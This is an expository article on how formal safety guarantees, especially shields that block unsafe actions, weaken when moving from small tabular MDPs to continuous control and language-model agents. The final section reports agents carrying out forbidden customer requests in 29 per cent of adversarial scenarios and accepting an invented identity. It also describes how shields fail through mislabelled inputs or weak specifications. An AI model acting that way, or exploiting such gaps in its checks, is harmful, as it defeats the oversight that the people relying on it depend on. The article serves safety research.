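# How formal safety guarantees weaken between small discrete settings and continuous or learned ones

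## What a formal safety guarantee assumes

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that an artificial agent will keep within some limit on its behaviour if stated assumptions hold. For example, a proof might show that a robot will stay out of a marked area, or that a learning program will not come to resist being switched off. Many of these proofs concern environments small enough for a proof to cover every case, with a few dozen situations and a handful of possible actions. The cases cannot all be listed for robots, neural networks and language models that operate software. Researchers who extend a proof to these systems often get a weaker guarantee, and how much weaker depends on what the original proof assumed.

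### A corridor with five cells

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an agent that collects rewards as it chooses actions and moves between states. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

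In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) works through an example with a vertical corridor of five cells. The agent can move up or down from the three middle cells, and the episode ends when it enters either end cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows the policy. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, the best available value of each move in the corridor is as follows.

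| Cell | Move up | Move down |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Lower | 0.81 | 1 |

If γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the upper and middle cells look worthless. If γ = 1, moving up from the middle cell is worth exactly as much as moving down, because the agent can always turn round later. The values then no longer show which direction leads to the goal.

The word "tabular" refers to tables like this one. In the tabular setting, an MDP has few enough states and actions that we can store a separate value for each state-action pair. Suppose the top end of the corridor is a drop, and the safety rule is never to enter it. An agent that chooses the action with the larger value in each row always moves down, and three comparisons are enough to confirm this.

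If the transition rule is known, a procedure called value iteration finds the right values. It starts from a guess and repeatedly recomputes every state's value as the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and γ times the expected value of the next state. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the corridor, if all values start at zero, the largest error is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and then 0.

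An agent that does not know the transition rule can use Q-learning instead. After each step it moves the entry for the pair it has just tried towards the reward it received plus γ times the best entry for the next state. The table provably converges to the correct values if the agent tries every pair infinitely often and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. In the corridor with a drop, one of the six pairs is moving up from the upper cell, so an agent that tries every pair infinitely often also goes over the edge infinitely often.

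### Three ways of leaving the table

"Scaling up" sounds like a single step. It covers at least three changes, which can occur separately and which damage different premises.

When states and actions are continuous, no table can list them all. A robot's joint angles and motor torques, for example, can take any value in a range. Dividing the ranges into intervals helps little, because ten intervals for each of twenty quantities already gives 10²⁰ cells. Choosing the best action, which in the corridor meant comparing the entries in one row of a table, becomes an optimization problem. A guarantee is still possible, however. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that enforce safety without exception in both discrete and continuous spaces, provided that someone can supply a model covering everything relevant to safety that the real system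 might do.

Function approximation, a separate change, replaces the table with a formula or neural network that shares its parameters across states, so correcting the value of one state shifts the values of others. A classic counterexample by Leemon Baird, which Murphy reproduces, shows that this can make learning fail even in a tiny world with seven states, two actions and rewards that are all zero. The true value of every state is therefore zero, which a linear formula with eight weights can represent exactly. The policy under evaluation always takes the action that leads to one particular state, but the data come from another policy that takes that action only one time in seven. A standard learning rule, which moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, then makes the weights grow without bound.

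Convergence can fail when a learner combines shared parameters, estimates that learn from other estimates, and off-policy learning, in which the agent learns the value of a policy other than the one it follows. The same rule with a linear formula does converge when the data come from the policy being evaluated. Researchers have since found several repairs. One takes the learning targets from a frozen older copy of the network, and a convergence proof now covers even some neural networks, if the input and the final weights stay bounded and the second-to-last layer is wide enough. These repairs restore convergence by adding assumptions about the learner that are unnecessary when the values are stored in a table.

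Language-model agents, which act by calling tools or writing text over many steps, change the setting further. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formalizes such an agent's task as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations but does not see the full state. The goal is a text, the observations are text or images, and the actions are tool calls and code. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with the older way of training chatbots, where the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and the episode ends. That older setting is a single-decision MDP.

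Text is discrete, so an agent with a cap on the length of its output has a finite set of actions, but the set is too large for this to help much. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of a hundred tokens. A harder problem is that nobody can write down the transition rule, which would have to specify how a mailbox, a code repository and the people who use them will respond to each message. The safety rule is also less precise. "Never enter the top cell" specifies a state, but to apply "do not leak confidential information", somebody has to decide which of countless texts count as a leak.

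### Four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee can be divided into a model of the environment, a specification, an assumption about the agent or learner, and a strength. All four are easy to see in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). A shield is a component outside the agent that blocks or replaces actions that could break the specification.

The shield is built from an abstraction of the environment, a simplified finite model that has to cover everything the real environment can do. The specification is a set of allowed histories, so it can express more than forbidden states. For example, it can require that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. The guarantee requires very little of the learner, because the shield checks its actions whatever algorithm produced them. The guarantee is that the specification always holds, during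 training as well as afterwards.

Each part can fail while the other three hold. If the real environment does something outside the abstraction, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. The specification can also be weakened. Krasowski and colleagues note that in practice researchers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation. A self-driving car may then keep an "always" guarantee that covers less. A specification can also fail from the start to capture what its designers wanted. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built this gap into the small test worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* by scoring agents on a function hidden from them.

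When a guarantee weakens outside a small discrete setting, the remedy depends on which assumption failed. For example, better training won't fix an abstraction that leaves out a pedestrian, and a more faithful simulator won't supply a rule that nobody managed to write down.

### Always, probably, on average, eventually

The word "safe" in a paper's title can refer to guarantees of different strengths. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. The strictest require the cost of every step to stay under its threshold with probability 1. Others bound the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode, or bound only the expected total cost, as constrained MDPs do.

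A bound in expectation still allows rare disasters. An agent that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 1,000 and no cost in the rest has an expected cost of 0.1, so it satisfies a limit of 0.1. However, the chance of at least one visit to an unsafe state can never exceed the expected number of visits, so an agent that keeps the expected number below 0.01 also keeps the chance of any visit below 0.01. The converse does not hold, because a low chance of a visit does not guarantee a low expected number of visits. An agent that enters the unsafe region in one episode out of a hundred, and then stays for a hundred steps, has an expected count of 1.

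Discounting weakens the guarantee because it makes later accidents count for less. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how much it weakens. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 500 steps, a limit designed to keep the chance of an accident below 1 per cent guarantees only, by their formula, that it stays below about 30 per cent.

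The same work gives a current example of a guarantee "with high probability". Its algorithm improves a robot's policy in a series of updates and estimates the policy's safety each time from trial runs. With probability at least 1 − Kδ, the theorem bounds how far the policy can violate its constraint over K updates, where δ is the failure chance allowed per update. If δ is 0.00001, the guaranteed probability is 99 per cent for a thousand updates but zero for a hundred thousand, at which point the bound is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing. A smaller δ restores the confidence with relatively few extra trial runs, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

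Mestres and colleagues trained walking, squatting and crawling policies for a humanoid robot and an obstacle-avoidance policy for a small drone. In simulation, their method violated the constraints much less often than a standard unconstrained algorithm, and the drone avoided obstacles on real hardware. They report that the experiments used fewer trial runs than the theorem requires and did not meet its condition on step sizes. They also report having no tight figures for the bias in their estimates, on which the bound depends. The robots behaved more safely than the bound would suggest, which is good experimental evidence for the method, but the formal guarantee does not cover these experiments because they did not meet its assumptions about the learner.

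The weakest kind of guarantee holds only "in the limit". Q-learning's convergence theorem, for example, guarantees that the table will eventually be right, but doesn't limit what happens before then. Wachi and colleagues therefore sort algorithms by whether their safety guarantee covers training or only the period after convergence. The difference matters a great deal for an agent that learns on a road, though it may hardly matter for one that learns in a simulator.

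### Average error and worst error

Value iteration works because it shrinks the uniform error, which is the largest error over all states. Machine learning usually measures and minimizes the average error, which can be much smaller. If a network is exactly right on 999 of 1,000 states and wrong by 10 on the last, its average error is 0.01 but its uniform error is 10.

Suppose each sweep of value iteration now adds an error of at most ε in every state. Each sweep also shrinks the old error by the factor γ, so the total settles at no more than ε/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100. With ε = 0.01, the error bound is 1, which is tolerable on that scale. But the network with the average error of 0.01 has a uniform error of 10, which raises the bound to 1,000. That bound is vacuous because it is larger than any possible value.

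The average error over a thousand states matches the error the agent encounters only if the agent visits them evenly, and it may visit the bad state often. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates, an effect Murphy discusses as maximization bias. If the error of 10 is an overestimate, the agent may steer towards the one state where its estimate is badly wrong.

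In a table, the remedy is to check each entry. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows how many samples the equivalent can require for neural networks. In a small demonstration, a network trained on 1,000 points of a wavy curve had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. The paper then proves a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs to recover every network of a given architecture to a given uniform accuracy. For 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an accuracy of about one in a thousand, the bound is roughly 10¹⁶⁰ samples, however the sample points are chosen. For accuracy on average, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

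The theorem covers the worst network of its class and a learner that has no information about the target except the architecture. Berner and colleagues point out that extra information can make the problem tractable, for example if the target is known to be close to a polynomial. The bound also concerns learning from samples alone, so it does not rule out methods that inspect a trained network's weights directly. It does rule out a general method for turning good test results into a guarantee about every input.

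## Shields that block unsafe actions, from gridworlds to continuous control

A shield checks only the action the agent has just chosen, so its guarantee doesn't require knowing what a neural network would do on every input. The guarantee that Alshiekh and colleagues proved therefore still holds when a network replaces a table. But it depends on having a finite model of the environment and a safe action in every situation, and both conditions are harder to meet when states and actions are continuous.

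### A water tank as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning agent opens and closes an inflow valve and has to find an energy-efficient way to fill the tank, without being told how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out whether it is open or closed. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

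The construction starts from two automata, which are finite sets of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. The specification automaton tracks the history of water levels and valve settings, and it enters an error state as soon as that history breaks a rule. Because of the three-second rule, its states have to record how recently the valve changed. The abstraction automaton describes how the water level can physically change. For example, if the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, the level one second later can be anything from 50 to 52 litres. This automaton records which changes are possible but not how probable they are.

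Pairing the states of the two automata gives a two-player game, which has 602 states in this example. In each round the environment picks the next observation, and then the controller picks "open" or "close". The controller loses if the specification automaton ever reaches its error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does.

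An algorithm can find this region by elimination. It starts with every state that is not an error, then repeatedly deletes any state in which some observation would leave the controller with no action that stays inside the remaining set, until there are no more states to delete. The procedure must end because the number of states is finite. The shield then allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in the winning region.

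In the water tank, the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the three-second rule and is not itself in the specification. An open valve can let in 6 litres before the controller may close it, and there may be no outflow in that time. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is acceptable, but from 94 it can reach 100. Similarly, the tank can lose 3 litres before the controller may reopen a closed valve, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 95 litres, and by the time it detected the danger, no permitted action could prevent the overflow.

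A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. Engineers can instead place the shield after the learner, where it replaces only unsafe actions. This works even for a finished policy that no longer learns. If the policy is still learning, the designer has to decide whether it records a penalty for the replaced action or the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

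Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification, always leaves at least one action available, and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action would have a non-zero chance of ending in a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. Learning in a discrete MDP still converges, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. For this, the learner generally needs access to the shield's state, and the shield has to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

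The proof guarantees safety only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. No controller can win against an environment that may do anything, so the game counts as a win for the controller once the environment departs from the abstraction. Suppose the valve breaks and lets in 5 litres a second. The level then rises faster than the abstraction permits, and the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", where the controller has won regardless of what follows. Every action now leads to a winning state, so the shield allows all of them, and the theorem remains true even if the tank overflows. A designer could add an emergency stop for such cases, but the proof would not cover what happened after it.

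### Gridworlds, a car and a submarine

The first experiments used tabular learning in gridworlds. In a grid of 9 by 9 cells, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a second grid of 15 by 9 cells, it also had to avoid another moving agent. The abstractions were exact, and computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

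Part of the speed came from having the learner rank several actions and the shield execute the first safe one, so a single step can update the values of up to four actions. In the larger world, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. Penalties led to worse routes there, which suggests that how a shield reports its interventions can affect performance even when safety is assured.

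The other two tests used neural networks. In one, a simulated car used a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a network in place of the table, to learn to drive around a block. The network received the car's continuous position and heading, while the shield received only a signal showing which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away. This was enough because the car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, so its turning radius was about 23 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

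In the Atari game Seaquest, a similar network controlled a submarine from images of the screen. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke these rules, and its score was about the same as without a shield. However, the shield took the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A physical vehicle would have to measure such quantities, so the guarantee would also depend on its sensors.

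The safety guarantee therefore still held with function approximation. Convergence was no longer guaranteed, because the argument for it assumes a learning algorithm that already converges without a shield. The car also shows that a finite abstraction can work for a continuous state if someone can find a coarse summary that is both small and sufficient.

### When no safe action exists

Continuous states can't always be summarized by a manageable number of discrete cells. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated robot that has to reach a target without a map. The robot's input is 30 continuous numbers, 23 of which are distances measured by laser (lidar). Dividing each number's range into ten intervals would give 10³⁰ cells, and halving the width of the intervals would multiply that by about a billion. A coarser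 grid needs less computation, but each cell then covers more situations, and the shield must block any action that is dangerous in even one of them.

Designers can avoid the grid by writing the safety rules as inequalities over real numbers and having a solver look for an action that satisfies them all. But this doesn't guarantee realizability, which requires a safe action in every situation that the environment can produce. Solving the finite game provides that guarantee by removing every state from which the controller could later run out of safe actions. With inequalities, the rules may contradict one another in some situations. The solver then finds no action, and a default such as braking may not be safe either.

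Testing is a poor way to establish that a shield will always have an action to permit. Besides its collision rules, the robot had a rule against going in circles, which stopped it from repeating a recent action in the same place. The rule depended on how many past steps the shield stored and how finely it distinguished between actions. With a memory of 100 steps and actions divided into only 3 classes, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 classes it never did, but a formal check showed that this version was unrealizable, meaning that some situations the 500 episodes never reached would leave no permitted action.

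The formal check has its own difficulty. Kim and colleagues write their rules in temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another, extended with comparisons between real numbers. The natural way to describe motion is to set the current position equal to the previous position plus the previous action, using an operator that refers to a variable's value at the previous step. Designers can nest this operator without limit, so a formula may depend on real numbers from arbitrarily far back. Realizability then becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every formula in finite time. Even a requirement as short as "y must always exceed the previous value of x" belongs to a class of formulas for which the problem is undecidable.

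Kim and colleagues make the problem decidable again by restricting what the rules can express. They assume that the motion relevant to safety is deterministic, so the current state and action determine the next values of the relevant variables. Rules can then use these next values instead of past ones. For example, if the position plus the action falls in region r, the robot will be in region r at the next step. To forbid a return to a region, the designer divides the space into finitely many regions and limits the ban to a finite number of steps. Kim and colleagues call the formulas that allow this rewriting the "anticipation fragment" and prove that their realizability is decidable. The collision rules can still use exact distances and angles, so the robot's movements remain continuous.

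A realizable rule can still allow unsafe actions. Kim and colleagues introduce their notation with an agent on a line that must not move below zero, which they encode as "if x is less than 1, the action must not be less than −1". They describe the example as highly simplified, and the rule is too weak. From x = 0.5 the agent may choose −0.8, which satisfies the formula but takes it to −0.3. Every state still has a safe action, as realizability requires, so a solver would not detect the mistake unless someone also gave it the intended property to check against.

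For the navigation robot, the team tested two fully trained policies, two partly trained ones, and a trained policy without its lidar readings. The table shows the percentages of the 500 runs for each combination that ended in success and in collision.

| Policy | No shield: success / collision | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both rules, with optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
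| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Without lidar | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The collision rules alone prevented crashes but often left the robot moving back and forth until time ran out. The loop rule recovered some of these runs. The optimizer in the last column picks a safe action close to the one the policy proposed. It made the largest difference for the policy without lidar, where the shield intervened most. For comparison, policies trained with a penalty that adapts to a limit on collisions still collided in 5 to 9 per cent of runs.

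The two 1 per cent entries in the bottom row are collisions with a verified shield in place. Kim and colleagues attribute them to limited sensing and expect more lidar beams to prevent them. The beams are about 15 degrees apart, so the gap between neighbouring beams is roughly a quarter of the distance from the sensor, and a corner or a thin obstacle can fit inside it. Competent policies rarely drove into such places, so their perfect scores did not reveal the problem. The proof covers every combination of sensor readings, but an obstacle between two beams does not appear in them.

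In the second test environment, which had no such gap, four simulated agents had to cross a shared space while keeping a minimum distance from one another, and the shield had access to all their positions. The shield cut collision rates from 35–49 per cent to zero and raised success rates from 53–66 per cent to 93–97 per cent. The unshielded agents had not been trained to avoid one another, so the comparison exaggerates the shield's benefit over a sensible alternative. However, the absence of collisions is what the theory predicts when the shield has complete information.

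The realizability check can reject a usable design because it requires a safe action even in states that a shielded robot could never reach. Kim and colleagues also list the time needed to compute a safe action as an open problem. Their shield gives the optimizer a time limit and, if that runs out, uses any action that satisfies the rules.

### A learned model in place of an abstraction

Both of these shields require a designer to describe the safety-relevant dynamics in advance. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) removes this requirement. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. At each step, the shield uses the model to simulate many possible futures under the current policy. If too large a share of them contain a violation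 within the next n steps, a separate backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over.

The guarantee is now that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. If the simulations used the true dynamics, (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) of them would be enough. With a learned model, the number rises to (2/ε²) ln(2/δ), which is about 1,060 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Running that many simulations is feasible, and the number does not depend on how many state variables there are.

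The theorem assumes that, in every state, the model's predicted distribution of next states differs from the true one by at most ε²/(2n²) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With ε = 0.1 and a horizon of n = 20 steps, this limit is 0.0000125. Training a world model reduces its average error on the situations the agent has met, but the theorem requires a bound on the error in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the assumption is strong and may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space. They suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant part might be enough in practice. But an agent that avoids danger gathers little data about dangerous states, where an accurate model matters most.

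Switching to the backup policy does not guarantee safety either, because that policy is also learned. Goodall and Belardinelli's assurance for when the backup policy is in control holds only if that policy has converged, and early in training it has not.

They tested the method on camera images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a vehicle must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They compared it with an agent that had the same kind of world model but was trained under a cost limit instead of a shield. In the simplest task, the three versions of the shielded agent averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations over a million frames, against 24,996 for the comparison agent. In a harder task, they averaged about 30,000 against 52,157 over 1.5 million frames. The shielded agents also earned less reward, with average returns of 9 to 11 in the harder task against about 16. The method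 roughly halved the number of violations, which is useful where accidents do little harm, but it still permitted thousands of them during training, unlike a shield that permits none.

The shield and the learner also conflicted in the experiments. The reward-seeking policy kept steering along the shortest path through a hazard, the backup policy kept braking, and the vehicle made little progress. To address this, Goodall and Belardinelli added a penalty for predicted violations to the reward-seeking policy's training. The penalty stabilized learning, although the simplest version appeared to diverge in longer runs. It also removed part of shielding's original appeal, which was that the learner needed no knowledge of safety.

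### Allowing a little risk

Even when the dynamics are known rather than learned, a probabilistic guarantee may be the only practical option, because sometimes no policy is perfectly safe, or the only perfectly safe policy is to stand still. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer et al., 2020) proposes blocking an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. For each action, the method calculates the lowest probability of an eventual violation that is still achievable after taking it. With δ = 0.5, for example, the shield blocks any action for which this probability is more than twice that of the safest action.

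This rule limits the risk of each step relative to the alternatives, but not the total. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample. An agent passes through two decision points and then a final stage that causes an accident with probability 10 per cent. At each decision point it can take a safe action or one that adds a separate 10 per cent chance of an accident. A single risky action raises the total risk to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, which is less than twice the unavoidable 10 per cent, so the shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. The same comparison allows the risky action at the second decision point. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent, so the shield does not keep the total below 20 per cent as it seemed to offer.

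A better rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Heck and colleagues prove that when the permitted risk is strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe agent alone. Five states are enough to show this. Suppose an agent is sent at random, with equal probability, to a left or right room, each containing a safe action and one that is certain to cause an accident, and the limit on accidents is 50 per cent. An agent that takes the dangerous action only in the left room, or only in the right, meets the limit exactly, but an agent that takes it in both rooms always has an accident.

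Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the dangerous action. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which the shield never observes. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that is dangerous only in the left room and so stays within the risk limit. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it fails to stop an agent that would take it in both. This problem does not arise in the classical setting, where the permitted risk is zero, because any action that could lead to an accident is unacceptable regardless of what happens elsewhere.

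A shield can still guarantee the limit if it fixes in advance which risks to allow, for instance the dangerous action on the left but not on the right. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated when allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They build approximations to saturated shields step by step from records of an agent's behaviour, adding a permission only if the worst agent the shield would then allow is still within the limit. Updating the shield between episodes is safe, but updating it during an episode can allow unsafe behaviour even though each version is safe on its own. In the two-room example, a shield that granted permission immediately would grant it in whichever room the agent entered.

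In one test, an agent managing a device's power supply without a shield exhausted the battery in 47.9 per cent of runs, well above the 5 per cent limit. A version of the older shield that compares differences in risk instead of ratios blocked nothing. The classical shield reduced the risk to zero but allowed only 77 per cent of the agent's choices, while a shield built during operation kept the risk at 4.7 per cent and allowed 84 per cent. For an agent that moved at random through a drone-delivery grid, however, the new shields that use the agent's history were no more permissive than the classical one. All of these shields also require complete knowledge of a finite MDP.

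*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead requires more information from the agent. It attaches to each state an allowance q, the probability of a future violation that is still permitted. With each action, the agent must declare how much allowance each possible next state would receive. The expected allowance after the action may not exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the two-room example, the agent could assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages to the permitted 0.5. This declaration gives the shield the information about the unvisited room that it would otherwise lack.

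For a finite MDP with known safety dynamics, this method keeps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state below the limit during and after training. It still allows policies whose reward is close to the best any safe policy can achieve. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive the agent's choices but no declaration about the branches the agent has not taken.

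### Estimating the probabilities from data

Calculating the allowances requires the true transition probabilities. Substituting frequencies observed in data ignores the uncertainty in them. If an accident has not occurred in 100 trials of an action, its estimated probability is zero, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 3.6 per cent. This uncertainty matters because an agent may repeat the action thousands of times.

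*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. It then assumes that an adversary chooses the values within the intervals, which makes shielding a game again. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows satisfies the safety limit in the real environment. As data accumulate, the intervals shrink and the shield blocks less.

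The experiments compared this robust shield with the 2025 method using plain frequency estimates. The environments were a media-streaming buffer, a gridworld with bombs and the game Pacman, each in two variants, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields built on frequency estimates frequently fell short of the required safety probability, often while earning high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever they could be constructed. In the harder version of Pacman, a robust shield could not be constructed with few samples, because the intervals were too wide to certify any policy as safe. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the measured safety rates are coarse and support the robust shield less strongly than the theorem does.

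The method's guarantee is based on data but still depends on a finite model. Pacman has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of the player and the ghost, but coins do not affect safety, and leaving them out reduces the model to 4,624 states. Even then, taking 1,000 samples of a single action in each state would require more than 4.6 million simulated steps. A finite abstraction lets the designer sample every state and so bound the uniform error. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem had to assume such a bound for a learned model of a continuous world.

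No number of samples can show that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If the designer sets that minimum at 1 per cent, the theorem does not cover an event that happens once in 1,000 steps, just as the water tank's abstraction does not cover the broken valve.

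## Shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent affects the outside world mainly through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund order 17 to the original card". A shield can intercept each call before it runs, just as the water tank's shield intercepted commands to the valve. Not having a full model of the environment matters less here, because many rules mention only the agent's calls and their results. The harder part is the specification, because companies write their rules in ordinary language, and the evidence that an agent followed them is often text as well.

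### From a written rule to a check

Consider the rule "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund". In temporal logic it becomes

G (refund(c) → O verified(c))

where c is a customer, G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and O means "at this step or an earlier one". A program can turn this formula into a small automaton for each customer. The automaton starts in an "unverified" state and moves to "verified" when an identity lookup succeeds. A refund in the unverified state would lead to an error state, so the shield blocks it. Suppose Ana owns order 17 and Ben owns order 18.

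| Proposed call | Recorded so far | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund order 17 | Nothing | Block |
| Look up Ana by email | Nothing | Allow; the lookup succeeds |
| Refund order 17 | Ana verified | Allow |
| Refund order 18 | Ana verified | Block |

The shield can read the tool's name and the order number directly from the call, and a database can supply the order's owner. But if the lookup tool replies in free text, the shield must also determine whether the reply means "verified". Some shields use a labelling model for this, which is a language model that reads the text and picks one label from a short fixed list. The rest of the check is deterministic.

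The shield in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses no labelling model, only fixed tests such as whether a field matches a text pattern or a count exceeds a limit. It also separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings, for example that the company's policy service supplies valid authorizations. If an observed event permanently breaks such an assumption, the shield blocks the agent. The water tank's shield instead allowed every action once the environment had departed from its model.

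### When the check is sound and the outcome is unsafe

Suppose the translator leaves out the customer and writes only that some successful verification must come before any refund. Ana's successful lookup then allows a refund on Ben's order. The shield enforces its formula without exception, and any proof about it remains valid, but the money can go to the wrong person.

A wrong label has the same effect. The lookup tool might return "No exact match; the closest account is Ana's." If the labelling model marks this as a success, the automaton moves to "verified" and the next refund goes through. The formula is correct, but one of its inputs is false.

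The facts a rule checks can also be accurate but not the ones that matter. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent, which had no shield, looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this invented identity, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. Because the lookup succeeded, it would have satisfied a rule that required only an earlier lookup. To catch this, the rule would also have to check where the name and postcode came from.

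### What 100 per cent conformance means

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a shield released in December 2025. For each proposed call, Agent-C passes the rules and the record of calls so far to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If no continuation of the record could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call. With an open-weight model, it can return to an earlier point in an unfinished call and sample different tokens, while with a closed model it requests a new call. When the attempts run out, it substitutes an error call that has no effect.

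Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it still complies afterward. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. The guarantee is also weaker than winning the water-tank game, because the solver checks only whether some compliant continuation exists. If a rule requires a receipt after every refund, the solver will allow a refund even when the receipt service is about to fail. This doesn't affect the identity check, which depends only on earlier calls.

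The main tests used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows percentages without and with Agent-C. "Utility" is the share of tasks the agent completed while following the policies.

| Agent and domain | Conformance: without / with | Utility: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 / 100 | 76.5 / 80.5 |
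| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 / 100 | 42.0 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 / 100 | 71.0 / 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 / 100 | 38.0 / 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 / 100 | 25.5 / 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 / 100 | 17.3 / 35.8 |

The team also wrote 17 adversarial retail scenarios, in which the customer pursued a forbidden goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent of them without a shield and in none with Agent-C.

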